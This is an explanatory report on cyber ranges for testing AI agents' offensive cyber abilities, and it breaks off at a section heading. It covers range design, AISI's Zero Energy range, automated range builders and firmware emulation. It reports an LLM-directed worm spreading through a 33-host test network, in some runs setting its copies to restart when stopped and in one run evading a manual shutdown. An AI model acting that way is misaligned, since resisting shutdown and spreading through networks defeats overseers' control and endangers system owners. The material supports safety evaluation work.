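# Cyber ranges for studying AI-enabled attacks: how they are built and what they can show

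## What a cyber range is and why AI attacks are tested in one

A cyber range, or range, is a network of machines built for running and observing attacks without affecting outside systems. The machines may be real computers, simulated in software, or a mix of both. They hold what a working network holds, such as user accounts, shared files, a website and sometimes a pump controller. Armed forces, universities and companies have used ranges for about twenty years to test defences and train staff. Since 2024, ranges have also been one of the main ways to test how well AI systems can attack a network.

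The open Internet is a poor place to test attacks because they could cause harm and because its topology, bandwidth, software versions and background attacks change all the time. Benzel, Braden and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Design, Deployment, and Use of the DETER Testbed* that nobody could truly repeat a security experiment there, even if it were prudent to try. AI adds another difficulty because nobody can yet determine a model's abilities from its internal workings. Estimates have to come from indirect tests and expert judgement, as Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* People deciding whether a model is safe to release therefore need a test system for it to attack.

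### The parts and their names

A host is any machine on the network, physical or virtual. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system, disk and network address. A program called the hypervisor runs the virtual machines and controls their access to hardware and the network. One large server can run dozens of virtual machines. The range's builders can save a copy of every disk and restore it after each attack.

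In the tests this report covers, the attacker is an agent, which is a language model that works towards a goal by issuing commands and reading their results. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes that text to a command line, returns the output, and gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Results depend on both the model and the harness, so *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for GPT-5.5 with Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, rather than for GPT-5.5 alone.

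A run is one complete attempt by an agent in a freshly reset range. Testers limit each run with a token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write (a token is a fragment of text, often a few letters long). The budget measures computing effort and affects the score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, allowed 100 million tokens per run in the ranges described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The best model's performance was still improving at that limit.

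"Vulnerability" can mean a specific flaw in certain versions of a product, which has a number in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list and usually a fix. It can also mean a general class of weakness, such as SQL injection, in which a web application passes a visitor's input to its database as if it were a command. A patch removes a specific flaw, but flaws of the same class keep appearing in new software. The 110 web vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues collected fall into 17 such classes.

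Whether a flaw is already catalogued affects what a test measures. An agent that exploits a catalogued flaw may be following a published description that it met in training or found by searching. An agent that finds an unreported flaw of a familiar class, in an application nobody has written about, has discovered some of the attack itself. Many ranges rely on planted vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses the builders added on purpose, and these can be catalogued or unreported flaws.

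After breaking into one host, intruders usually use it to reach others on the same network that hold something more valuable, which security professionals call lateral movement. A worm is a program that spreads this way without human help, by copying itself from host to host. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a worm directed by a language model spread through a range of 33 virtual machines.

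### How a range differs from its neighbours

Unlike a mathematical simulation of an attack, a cyber range contains working software to break into. *Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense* (Lange, Kott and colleagues, 2017), a report by a NATO team, puts ranges in a different category from models borrowed from epidemiology. In those models, each host is susceptible, infected or recovered, and equations move hosts from one state to the next. The modeller has to supply the infection rate. In a range, researchers can measure that rate because an attacker has to actually break into each host.

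A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, uses working software, but very little of it. The player connects to a vulnerable server, searches for a hidden piece of text called the flag, and submits it for points. CTFs come from public competitions, whose puzzles cover fields such as cryptography and reverse engineering. A typical challenge has a single target, though some spread over a handful of machines.

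A honeypot is a decoy host that a defender places on a live network in the hope that real intruders will attack it. It yields evidence about real attackers, which no range can. But the defender cannot choose who comes or make them come again under changed conditions. (Builders sometimes put honeypots inside a range as traps, as Liu and colleagues did.)

In a penetration test, professionals attack a live network with its owner's permission. The test is highly realistic and gives the owner a list of things to repair. However, the testers must avoid breaking anything that people depend on, and they cannot restore the network to its earlier state to repeat the attack. Their findings also apply only to that network at the time of the test.

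Lange and colleagues observed that contests between human attackers and defenders are hard to repeat, which makes it difficult to generalise from them. Even inside a range, people who have broken into a network once know their way around it the next time. If testers wipe an AI agent's memory, it can start again from the same position as often as the budget allows. Its runs will still differ, sometimes widely, but the testers can count how often it succeeds.

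### Three ways to represent a machine

Each machine in a cyber range can be a model, a software emulation, or the real device. These options are usually compared by fidelity, which is how closely a part of the range matches what it represents in the respects that affect the result. *Design Considerations for Building Credible Security Testbeds* (2019), a review of test networks for industrial control systems, reports that physical equipment typically ranks highest on fidelity and pure software models lowest.

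A simulated host is a short program or an entry in a table. It might record that the host is running, that it has a certain weakness, and that an attack on it works seven times in ten. Thousands of such hosts fit on one computer, and the simulation gives the same result every time it starts from the same values. But it includes only what its author put in. *An Integrated Experimental Environment for Distributed Systems and Networks* (White, Lepreau and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a heavily loaded computer, where interrupt handling affects the outcome but an abstract simulator may miss it. Such omissions matter even more for a language-model agent, because much of its skill lies in typing commands, reading error messages and trying something else, and a table entry produces no error messages.

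Emulation runs real software on imitated hardware. A virtual machine runs the same operating system and applications as an office computer, so an agent encounters the same login screens and bugs. Each virtual machine needs memory and disk space, which limits most ranges to tens or hundreds of hosts. Restoring the saved disks lets every run start from the same state, although timing will vary slightly. Equipment is harder to emulate when its software depends on unusual hardware, which is especially a problem with industrial controllers and household devices.

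The meaning of "emulation" has changed since the older papers. White and colleagues used it for real PCs joined by an artificial network, in which intermediate machines added delays and dropped packets to imitate long-distance links. Ranges for AI agents generally emulate the PCs as well.

Real devices give the most confidence that the target behaves as it would outside the range. But they cost money, take up space, and may need to be reset by hand, and a successful attack can ruin them, so builders tend to use them sparingly. DETER, the range that Benzel and colleagues described, used ordinary PCs as routers because experimenters could reprogram them, then added a few commercial routers to recover some of the lost realism.

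How realistic a range should be depends on the question it is used to answer. In *The DETER Project*, Mirkovic, Benzel and colleagues (2010) wrote that an experimenter must first work out which aspects of the real world the experiment has to reproduce, and how closely. They found that many users treated this step as overhead and ended up with flawed results. Virtual machines work as well as physical ones for testing whether an agent will try a stolen password on other hosts, because the login software is identical. But a virtual machine with a picture of a turbine on it would show very little about whether the agent can damage a real one.

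### From network testbeds to ranges for AI agents

Researchers first developed the technique to test network software, not for security. Emulab, at the University of Utah, started around 2000, and by 2002 its software controlled 168 PCs there and another 50 at the University of Kentucky. A researcher submitted a written description of a network. Within a few minutes, the software picked free PCs, loaded an operating system on each, and set the switches so that the chosen machines could communicate only with one another. Many groups could share one cluster, and any of them could rebuild an old experiment from its description.

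DETER applied the same software to attacks. The US Department of Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation put $10.8 million into it and a companion project on test methods, according to Route Fifty's *Internet security test bed goes coast to coast* (2004). Worms were among the reasons, because researchers then knew little about how self-propagating code behaves in a system as complex as the Internet. The project's founding statement, *Cyber Defense Technology Networking and Evaluation*, said that researchers had so far tested defences only in private laboratories too small to represent a large working network. It called for about 1,000 PCs, fully isolated from the Internet. DETER opened in March 2004 but stayed well short of that number, with roughly 300 machines in 2007 and 400 in 2010. By 2010, 1,387 people in 14 countries had used it.

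A military version followed after a 2008 US government cybersecurity initiative called for a dedicated test network. The defence research agency DARPA took on building it as the National Cyber Range. Its programme manager, Michael VanPutte, said in AFCEA's *Defense Researchers Developing National Cyber Test Range* (2009) that setting up a test network could take weeks or months, and that he wanted test directors to lay one out by dragging and dropping. ISI, the institute that hosts DETER, announced that the DETER team and the University of Utah had joined a group of contractors working on parts of the facility. DARPA handed the range to the Pentagon's test organisation in October 2012, and the range ran seven large experiments in a trial year that ended that November, according to the DARPA release *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (2012). The range combined many virtual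 machines with physical hardware and artificial traffic. *National Cyber Range Overview* (Ferguson, Tall and Olsen, 2014) named realism inside an isolated network as the special challenge.

Most ranges, though, came to be used for teaching. A 2013 Australian survey that Lange and colleagues summarise found that training was the predominant use, and NIST, the US standards institute, defines *cyber range* in its glossary by its use in hands-on training. Even DETER has had more users in education (more than 20,000) than in research (more than 1,000), according to *DeterLab Testbed for Cybersecurity Experimentation* (Benzel, Mirkovic and colleagues, 2023).

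Many training ranges and simulated networks already existed when AI developers and governments began looking for somewhere to test language-model agents, but few were suitable. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025), one of the institute's range designers, complained that training ranges often exist to demonstrate one vulnerability and offer the player few ways to go wrong. Researchers had built the simulated networks for an earlier kind of AI, reinforcement-learning programs that improve by trial and error. Early experiments in one simulator, CybORG, had a single subnet and few hosts, according to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026), though later versions added several subnets and active defenders. AISI decided to build its own ranges from virtual machines. By June 2026 Liu and colleagues had publicly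 released eight, with 156 internal hosts in total.

### Why single-machine challenges stopped being enough

AISI had started with CTFs because a computer can grade one by comparing two pieces of text, and public competitions come with records of how long human players took. But players post their solutions to public challenges online, so a model may have been trained on them. AISI had commissioned its own challenges before it adapted public ones, because it thought it knew better than the competitions' organisers which risks it wanted to model.

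No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. Once most models pass a test, it no longer distinguishes strong models from very strong ones. The testing company Irregular reports in *Introducing SOLVE+* that many benchmarks built on single cyber tasks are reaching this point.

Harder puzzles would have solved that problem, but Ghanem lists many features of real networks that the puzzles would still lack. Nearly all of the targets run Linux, while company networks are full of Windows machines. The network is flat, which means that every host can reach every other, so one quick scan shows the agent everything on it. There are hardly any false trails, and nobody is watching for intruders. Real intrusions also involve long stretches of dull searching, which competition organisers leave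 out because players would hate it. Ghanem suspects that human and machine attackers may differ most in this kind of work. He concedes that one could fix any of these gaps in a CTF, but his team judged it simpler to build whole networks.

A range also tests whether a model can combine the steps of an attack. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models commonly do well at separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to carry them out in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. The failure it describes implies the opposite, because a model that passes every part but cannot finish the whole is less dangerous than its scores suggest. In either case, single-task scores are misleading, and the remedy is to test the whole attack. In the ranges of Liu and colleagues, where agents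 had to get from one compromised host to others, the best of six systems solved 31.7% of the tasks. This figure is not directly comparable with AISI's 73%, because the models and tasks were different, but it suggests that skill at puzzles does not fully carry over to ranges.

Ranges have gaps too. At the time of Ghanem's talk, AISI's ranges started with the agent already inside the network, so they did not test how it would get in. Few included an active defender, a person or AI system that watches the range and responds during the attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests that do. A range also takes far more labour than a puzzle, and most people who know how to build a convincing company network already have jobs defending real networks.

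Anyone who tests an AI agent in a cyber range has to decide how to make the range resemble a real network, what conclusions about real networks the results support, and how to run the tests safely when the agent is good at breaking into systems.

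## Building a simulated company network

Anyone building a company network for an AI agent to attack has to decide which operating systems the hosts run, which hosts can reach one another, how the network checks users' identities, where to put the weaknesses, and how to restore everything after a run. FakeCorp, the 33-host range in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, is a good example of these choices because its builders published a list of every host and its weaknesses. Researchers from the University of Toronto and three other institutions built it in 2026 to test a worm whose language model was small enough to run on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models.

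### The mix of machines

FakeCorp has 20 ordinary Linux servers and workstations, five Linux hosts labeled as having GPUs, four Windows hosts, and four hosts that stand in for devices such as a printer and a camera. The oldest host runs Windows Server 2008 R2, and the newest run the 2024 release of Ubuntu Linux. Old systems are easier to attack because their makers stop issuing fixes while instructions for attacking them stay online.

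An office network would have far more Windows machines than FakeCorp. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the network that the Singapore Armed Forces used for a large cyber defence exercise in 2025. Of its 46 hosts, 37 (80%) ran Windows, including 30 desktop machines and seven servers. In FakeCorp, only four hosts (12%) run Windows, and all four run server editions, so the range has no ordinary employee's Windows PC.

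This probably helped the worm. It gained administrator access in 31 of 140 attempts on the Windows hosts (22%) and in 306 of 856 attempts on the other hosts (36%). The researchers suggest that most of what the model had learned about administering Windows involved using a mouse and menus, whereas the worm had to type commands. The comparison is rough, because the Windows hosts also had different weaknesses, and the worm could enter one of them only with a password stolen elsewhere.

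### Which hosts can reach which

FakeCorp is a flat network, which its builders call a worst case. In a segmented network, routers and firewalls divide the hosts into smaller networks (subnets) and restrict the traffic between them. An attacker then has to discover the other subnets, take over a host that can reach one of them, and relay further attacks through it.

The exercise network in Singapore had four compartments: public-facing servers, internal servers, users' machines and administrators' machines. Before building their own system, Tung and colleagues tried two existing agent harnesses on this network, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. One harness broke into a first host in all three of its runs. It then scanned only one internal subnet, which limited the targets it could find, and it never attempted lateral movement. The layout was not the only obstacle,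 because the harness's connection to the first host also kept dropping.

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on networks with three layers, each containing one vulnerable host. Between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that captured the first host failed to complete the rest of the route. Breaking into one machine therefore does not reliably predict whether an agent can cross a segmented network.

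FakeCorp has a few obstacles of this kind, but they come from passwords rather than its layout. The builders' intended attacks on five of the 33 hosts require a password taken from another host. The worm can attack the other 28 in any order.

### Identity systems

Most large organisations with Windows machines manage them through Active Directory, Microsoft's system for storing accounts and controlling what each one can do. A domain is a group of machines and users managed together, and its domain controllers are the servers that check passwords. One or more domains make up a forest. By default, an administrator of one forest has no rights in another, but companies often link forests so that staff can use both.

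Active Directory can make an attack harder, because an agent has to work out which accounts have which rights, often by tracing several layers of groups. But it can also make one easier, since an attacker who becomes a domain administrator controls every machine in the domain without having to break into each one.

FakeCorp's host list includes no domain controller, the server that would manage accounts centrally. Each machine keeps its own accounts, so the worm had to compromise the machines one at a time, except where the builders had reused a password. In one run, the researchers accidentally packaged the worm's code with a configuration file containing the management passwords for the FakeCorp hosts. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread much faster. The researchers excluded this run from their results, but it shows the kind of advantage a worm would gain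 by capturing a domain controller.

Other ranges do include Active Directory. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) used GOAD, a deliberately vulnerable practice network with three domains in two forests. The forests trust each other's accounts, and GOAD's builders turned off a safeguard that limits what accounts from the other forest can do. Every attempt started with a valid low-privilege account. These settings all favour the attacker, and the paper warns that agents might fail in different ways on a network with the safeguard on.

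The two ranges in *BlueSTAR* (2026) are closer to an ordinary office network. Each has a Windows domain with two domain controllers, a service that issues digital certificates, and separate subnets for human resources, finance, engineering and IT.

### Where the weaknesses go

Every FakeCorp host has at least one planted vulnerability, and on 22 of the 33 an attacker needs two steps, one to get in and another to become administrator. The builders drew the weaknesses from three public lists. Eleven came from a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The other two lists are the OWASP Top 10, which ranks common categories of weakness in web applications, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. The weaknesses include injection flaws, missing access checks, default passwords and careless file permissions. The builders gave three hosts flaws that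 became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended, to test whether the worm could use information it received during the run.

Each weakness is therefore realistic, but the builders acknowledge that weaknesses are unrealistically common in the network. A real company has many hosts that an intruder cannot break into with the tools available, and the intruder loses time on them. Every host in FakeCorp is vulnerable by design, and none runs antivirus or other security software. Researchers can use it to test whether the worm can exploit a weakness that is certain to be there, but not how well the worm would find a few vulnerable hosts among hundreds of secure ones. Liu and colleagues included services without planted weaknesses in their ranges for this reason.

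The choice of weaknesses can also change the score greatly. In FakeCorp, the worm succeeded in all 15 of its attempts on one web application and in 1 of 54 attempts on another. Replacing a few of the hard hosts with easy ones would have raised the overall score without any change to the worm.

Part of the difficulty is finding the weaknesses. Liu and colleagues offer each task in their multi-host ranges at three levels of help. The agent gets only the address of the entry point at the first level, a map of the network at the second, and the specific flaws with hints at the third. More concrete hints raised the best system's success rate on these tasks from 31.7% to 46.3%. It still failed more than half the time, so carrying out the attack was hard even for an agent that knew where to look.

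### Planted and unplanted routes

Many builders link weaknesses into a complete route from the agent's starting point to its goal, rather than only scattering them. AISI did this in The Last Ones, a corporate network that requires 32 steps to take over. According to *Cyber Ranges for AI* by SpecterOps, a US security company, the institute credits the company with helping to design and build the network. AISI describes the network as small and weakly defended, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

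A planted route tells the builders what the attacker should do next at every point, so they can give credit for partial progress. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, score a run on The Last Ones by the share of the 32 steps that the agent completes. The steps are unequal, though. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole route. The best run up to February 2026 covered 22 steps, which would take the expert about six hours. That leaves eight hours for the last ten steps, so on average each of them takes about three times as long as an earlier one. (Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the route in April.)

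The disadvantage of a planted route is that someone had to devise it. An agent on a planted range can therefore assume that a solution exists and that anything odd is probably part of it, whereas an intruder on a real network can't make either assumption.

AISI left out the planted route in Zero Energy, which it announced on 1 December 2026. The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, which quotes the institute's technical report. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) adds that the design process included threat modelling, in which designers work out who might attack a system and how.

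Zero Energy has three separate Active Directory forests for the corporate network, management and research, so a compromised office account should not give an intruder access to the research forest. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, which keeps their passwords off machines where an intruder might collect them. Traffic inside the network is signed or encrypted, so an attacker cannot easily read or alter it. The hosts also run security software.

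The agent starts on a Linux machine connected to the network, with no account in any of the forests. Its only instruction is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. In FakeCorp, by contrast, the builders gave the worm login details for three hosts and made sure there was a way into all the others.

Without a planted route, nobody knows in advance whether the range can be solved. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy in every attempt. If AISI had tested only that model, it could not have said whether the model was too weak or the network had no exploitable route. AISI found out only when two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the range in every run they completed. AISI had wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in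 five hours*.

The builders influenced the network's weaknesses even though they did not plant them. AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The software lacked any fixes issued from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services earlier than they should have. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will have two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Separate scores for the two would show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in.

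### One pool of graphics processors

The worm tested in FakeCorp was meant to run its language model on GPUs that it captured. The researchers wanted 15 runs of seven days each. With a real GPU in each of the five designated hosts, running 15 copies of the network at once would have required 75 GPUs. The researchers had 30, enough for at most six copies at a time, so the experiment would have taken three weeks.

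The 15 copies of the simulated network ran at the same time, in a single week, and shared a pool of 30 GPUs outside the networks. Each GPU held one copy of the language model. The 20 newer GPUs could each answer about six requests at a time and the 10 older ones about three, for a total of roughly 150, or ten for each copy of the network.

The five designated hosts therefore had no GPUs. When the worm captured one, it launched extra copies of itself there, as it would have on a machine with a GPU. But those copies sent their requests back through the chain of earlier infected machines to the first attacking machine, which passed them to the pool. No main run tested whether the worm could install and start its own model on a captured host.

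The researchers tested that step separately, on the same five hosts with real GPUs attached. They gave the agent administrator passwords so it did not have to break in first. In 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), the agent got the model running and started a copy of the worm that used it. On the same hosts, it started an ordinary copy, without a local model, in 30 of 32 attempts (93.8%). The researchers attribute most of the difference to the extra work of setting up the software that serves a model.

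The researchers argue that the pool did not inflate the number of infected hosts, because a worm that fails to start a new model can keep using the ones it already has. They accept that the worm may have spread faster than it would for an attacker who starts with one GPU. But the worm took about five days to reach half the network and every run ended after seven, so a slower worm would also have infected fewer hosts by the end.

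The argument also assumes that the earlier GPUs have enough capacity to run all the worm's copies. In the main runs they always did, because each copy of the network had its full share of the pool from the first hour. A worm that starts with one GPU would have to divide it among all its copies until it captured another. The main question the shared pool left untested is whether the worm could capture GPUs fast enough to keep growing. The separate test does not answer this, because it measured installation alone, without making a whole network depend on the result.

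### Resetting between runs

Restoring saved disks before each run matters because changes left by one attack can make the next one easier or harder. A password or an open connection from the previous attack lets the next agent skip a step, and a service that the last agent crashed may make a step impossible. Liu and colleagues handle this with CAGE, a program that sets up their ranges, connects the agent, and resets everything between runs.

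Active Directory makes it harder to restore individual machines to an earlier state. Each machine in a domain shares a secret with the domain controllers, and the secret changes periodically. If a builder restores one machine but not the controllers, they may reject it because its copy of the secret is out of date, so it is safer to restore the whole domain together.

A fresh copy can be faulty. In 10 of the 15 FakeCorp runs, a setup error on one host prevented the worm from exploiting it. The researchers noticed the error and calculated the worm's success rate on that host from the other five runs. If they had missed the error, the host would have looked hard to break into. A quick test of every planted weakness after each reset would catch such mistakes.

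Stopping a worm by hand is unreliable. In the run with the leaked management passwords, the researchers tried to shut down every copy after 80 hours but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave of infections. In two other runs, the agent had set its copies to restart automatically if stopped. Restoring the disks from outside, through the hypervisor, avoids the need to find every copy.

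The builders did not reset FakeCorp's hosts during a run. Several copies of the worm could attack the same host in turn, and a failed attempt sometimes left a service in a state that the next copy could not exploit. The same would happen on a real network, so resetting the hosts would have made the range less realistic.

### Building ranges automatically

Tung and colleagues report that writing two attack routes for a three-day scenario in the Singapore exercise took up to 30 person-months. AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time it was used. According to Infobae, the institute now worries that new ranges could become too easy before they are finished.

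AgentCyberRange, the collection that Liu and colleagues released, runs ranges automatically, but experts designed its eight networks. Each network has about 20 internal hosts and several layers with restricted connections. The networks also include things that older practice ranges lack, such as internal wikis, systems that build and test software, and AI applications.

The designers know what weaknesses their ranges contain, since they can reveal them to the agent as hints. For the web applications in the collection, they also prohibit flaws that an attacker could not discover and exploit from outside, such as one that requires knowing private names in the source code. When an agent reports a success, CAGE checks the running system for evidence of it. A confirmed success proves that the task can be solved. If every agent fails, the task may still be solvable, but the argument that it is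 rests on the designers' knowledge.

Jiang and colleagues' system, RangeFactory, automates the design as well. It starts with small test environments that each contain one catalogued flaw in a network service. An AI agent attacks each environment to confirm that the flaw can be exploited. A second agent then determines what the attacker has gained, such as the ability to read files, run commands or reach another network. Of 257 environments, 239 passed this stage.

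The system then takes a template of a company network with three layers and chooses a flaw for each layer. The earlier flaws must give the attacker what they need to exploit the later ones. For example, if the second attack involves running a command on the first host, the first flaw can't be one that only lets the attacker read files there. The system checked 23,789 combinations and rejected 92.3% of them before building anything. This left 1,840 candidate ranges, made up of 460 different routes, each in networks of four sizes.

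Two flaws that seem compatible may not work together in practice, perhaps because a firewall blocks a connection or the captured host lacks a necessary tool. RangeFactory therefore builds every candidate range, and an agent with instructions for each separate flaw tries to complete the whole attack. A program checks whether the agent has reached a hidden objective at each layer. If the attack fails, another agent decides whether the attacker made a mistake or the flaws do not work together. If it was a mistake, the attacker tries again. The system kept 1,148 ranges, or 62.4% of the candidates.

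Building a candidate range and trying the attack once took 16.2 minutes on average, so all 1,840 took about 500 hours of machine time. The researchers also audited 150 of the accepted ranges. In 146 of them, the flaw still behaved as it had in its original environment, and in 142, the system had correctly described what the flaw required and provided.

Having an agent complete each range before it is accepted is a stronger check than relying on the designer's word. A successful run shows that one route exists, but it does not rule out easier, unplanned ones. The check also favours ranges that suit the agent, which had one hour and 300 turns. A better attacker might have solved some of the 692 rejected ranges, and those would be the most useful for testing stronger models.

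The 1,148 accepted ranges are also less varied than their number suggests. They contain 287 different routes, each in networks of four sizes, and all come from five templates with one vulnerable host per layer. Comparing results across the four sizes helps test whether extra hosts distract an agent, but it reveals little about how the agent would cope with a network of a different shape.

AEGIS, which Tung and colleagues built after the existing harnesses failed, works on a network that people have already designed. It scans every host for flaws, then tests each flaw from a machine in the same compartment as the host, so that a firewall cannot make a working attack look broken. The agent has to leave a file on the target, and AEGIS checks for the file through the virtual machine software instead of relying on the agent's report. After these tests, AEGIS tries to join the attacks into a route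 by carrying them out. This process cut the work from months to days.

### Composed networks and networks that grew

A real company's network is rarely built to a single design, and it collects weaknesses as the company changes. Former employees' accounts remain, a server set up for a trial may still be running five years later, and after a merger two sets of administrators may have rights over the same machines. Intruders often benefit from these weaknesses.

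Composed ranges reproduce the individual parts of a company network well, since the software and its flaws are real. RangeFactory's flaws date from 2010 to 2026 and affect 122 products. But the system combines two flaws in a network when the first gives an attacker what the second requires, whether or not companies tend to have both. Its templates come from published reference designs, which describe how a network ought to look. Every building block is a catalogued software flaw, which would exclude weaknesses such as an old account with too many rights.

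Even networks designed by experts differ from real ones. According to Help Net Security, AISI concedes that Zero Energy has no real users and none of the clutter that builds up over the years. It is also small and runs entirely on the simulated company's own machines, while most organisations now depend on cloud services to check who their users are.

Participants in the Singapore exercise rated AEGIS's routes about as believable as those written by people. This is good evidence that automation can match human designers, but it doesn't show that either kind of route resembles a real intrusion, because the comparison included only artificial routes.

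It is unclear whether a grown network would be easier or harder to attack. Forgotten accounts and unpatched servers give an intruder more ways in, but the network is also larger, most of its oddities lead nowhere, and no one has guaranteed that a route exists. A grown version of Zero Energy's network may well be easier to attack, since Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks the simulated one may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. FakeCorp is probably easier to attack than a real company's network, because few companies have an exploitable weakness on every machine and no barriers between them.

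Builders can narrow the gap by choosing weaknesses based on how common they are. The ranges in *BlueSTAR* include a misconfigured certificate service because SpecterOps had found that fault in most of the real company certificate systems it documented. To do this for a whole network, builders would need to know which weaknesses tend to occur together in the same company, and the public catalogues used to build FakeCorp do not record that.

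## Simulating IoT and industrial devices

A virtual machine can stand in for an office server because both run the same software on the same type of processor. Company networks also contain printers, cameras, door locks and thermostats, which are called Internet of Things (IoT) devices. Factories and utilities also have industrial controllers, the small computers that open valves and start motors. Range builders find these devices much harder to imitate than servers, and many imitate only how they behave over the network.

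### Why small devices are hard to imitate

Most PCs and servers have x86 processors, while small devices usually have ARM or MIPS processors, which use different instructions. A range that runs on x86 servers has to translate those instructions or replace the device's programs with ones that run on x86. In *FirmPilot*, Shen, Zhang and Xu (2026) tried to run the software of thousands of devices, mostly from makers of routers and other network equipment. About 90% of the copies that worked were for ARM or MIPS.

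Firmware, the software a manufacturer stores in a device, is written for specific chips. It may read its settings from a particular memory chip or wait for a signal from a camera sensor, and stop if it receives no response. For one ASUS router, Shen and colleagues' system had to reconstruct 198 stored settings before anyone could reach the router's web page.

Small devices also have little memory and storage, so an intruder may not have room to install tools. Many locks and sensors communicate by low-power radio and reach the main network only through a hub. Distance, interference and flat batteries affect these devices but are absent from a virtual network.

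Industrial controllers add a further difficulty because a convincing simulation has to include the machinery they control. A controller reads sensors and drives motors, so its next reading depends on what its last command did to the machinery.

### A virtual machine in the device's place

The cheapest option is to install a small Linux system on a virtual machine and write a program that responds like a camera or thermostat. Builders can copy and reset the virtual machine like any other host. It can use the same network protocols as the real device, so its traffic can look realistic. But the builder has written both the camera's web page and the flaw behind it, so an attack that works on the simulated camera may not work on a real one.

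This approach suits large networks. The Gotham testbed, which researchers in Spain introduced in 2022, represented 100 IoT devices with virtual machines and containers (packages of software that share one operating system). It connected them through 30 switches and 10 routers. The researchers ran the Mirai malware and other attacks on the testbed and recorded the traffic so that others could train intrusion detectors.

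Other groups record real devices. CICIoT2023, a dataset from the University of New Brunswick, contains traffic from 33 kinds of attack on a network of 105 devices. Such recordings include quirks that scripted devices lack, and builders can use them to check how closely their scripts match real devices. They cannot replace a range, though, because a recording does not respond to an agent's actions.

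### Running the maker's own firmware

A builder can also download a device's firmware from its maker and run it in an emulator that imitates the device's processor, a method called firmware emulation or rehosting. The builder unpacks the file, identifies the processor, creates a virtual disk, starts the system and connects it to a network. The range then contains the maker's real programs, including their flaws, without anyone having to buy the device.

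Firmadyne (2016) pioneered large-scale firmware emulation, mainly for routers and cameras, according to *Relocate and Emulate* (2026). Its successor, FirmAE (2020), applies fixes where firmware tends to fail during start-up. According to *FirmCure* (2026), FirmAE aims to get as many services running as possible without imitating all the hardware faithfully. FirmAE gets a web page to respond for 79.4% of the 1,122 firmware files in its own benchmark. FirmAE's developers reported about 16% for Firmadyne on nearly the same set.

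FirmAE does much worse on firmware in general than on the benchmark. When Shen and colleagues ran it on 10,033 files from a broader collection, it succeeded on 25.5%. For D-Link products, its success rate was 88.2% on the benchmark and 6.8% on the broader collection. The researchers attribute the gap to how closely the benchmark matches FirmAE's built-in templates.

The researchers' own system, FirmPilot, uses language-model agents to read the error logs and propose missing settings, start-up commands or network addresses. It restarts the firmware after each change to check whether the change helped. FirmPilot raised the success rate on the broader collection to 52.4%. The improvement depended on the structure around the model. Claude Code, a general coding agent, reached only 5.4% with the same model and the same 40 minutes per file.

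Almost half of the files still failed. Of these 4,777 failures, 55% occurred while the firmware was running, 35% while the system was unpacking or registering the file, and 10% because of the processor type. If a builder uses only firmware that works, the range will over-represent devices that are easy to emulate. FirmPilot succeeded on 81% of files from the manufacturer EnGenius and 13% of those from AVM.

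The definition of success is also generous, because a login page or a redirect counts. *FirmCure* justifies using web pages as the measure by arguing that they are the most important way into IoT devices and are sensitive to errors in the emulated environment. But an emulated camera may show its login page without being able to produce a picture.

Shen and colleagues ran 33 public attack modules against the 5,256 systems they had got working. They confirmed 193 of the findings by hand, of which 30 were known software flaws and 163 were cases where a default password or similar weakness let them in. This shows that some real flaws survive emulation, but only tests on the physical devices would show how many do not. Some of the password findings could be artefacts of the emulation, since the emulator had filled in thousands of missing settings that govern access.

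These systems all handle firmware based on Linux. Many industrial controllers run smaller, specialised operating systems, which are even harder to emulate. *Firmware Re-hosting Through Static Binary-level Porting* (2021) describes adapting firmware from one circuit board to another that the emulator already supported. Success had to be defined separately for each piece of firmware. For one group, it meant that the firmware got as far as starting its application.

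### Real devices and simulated machinery

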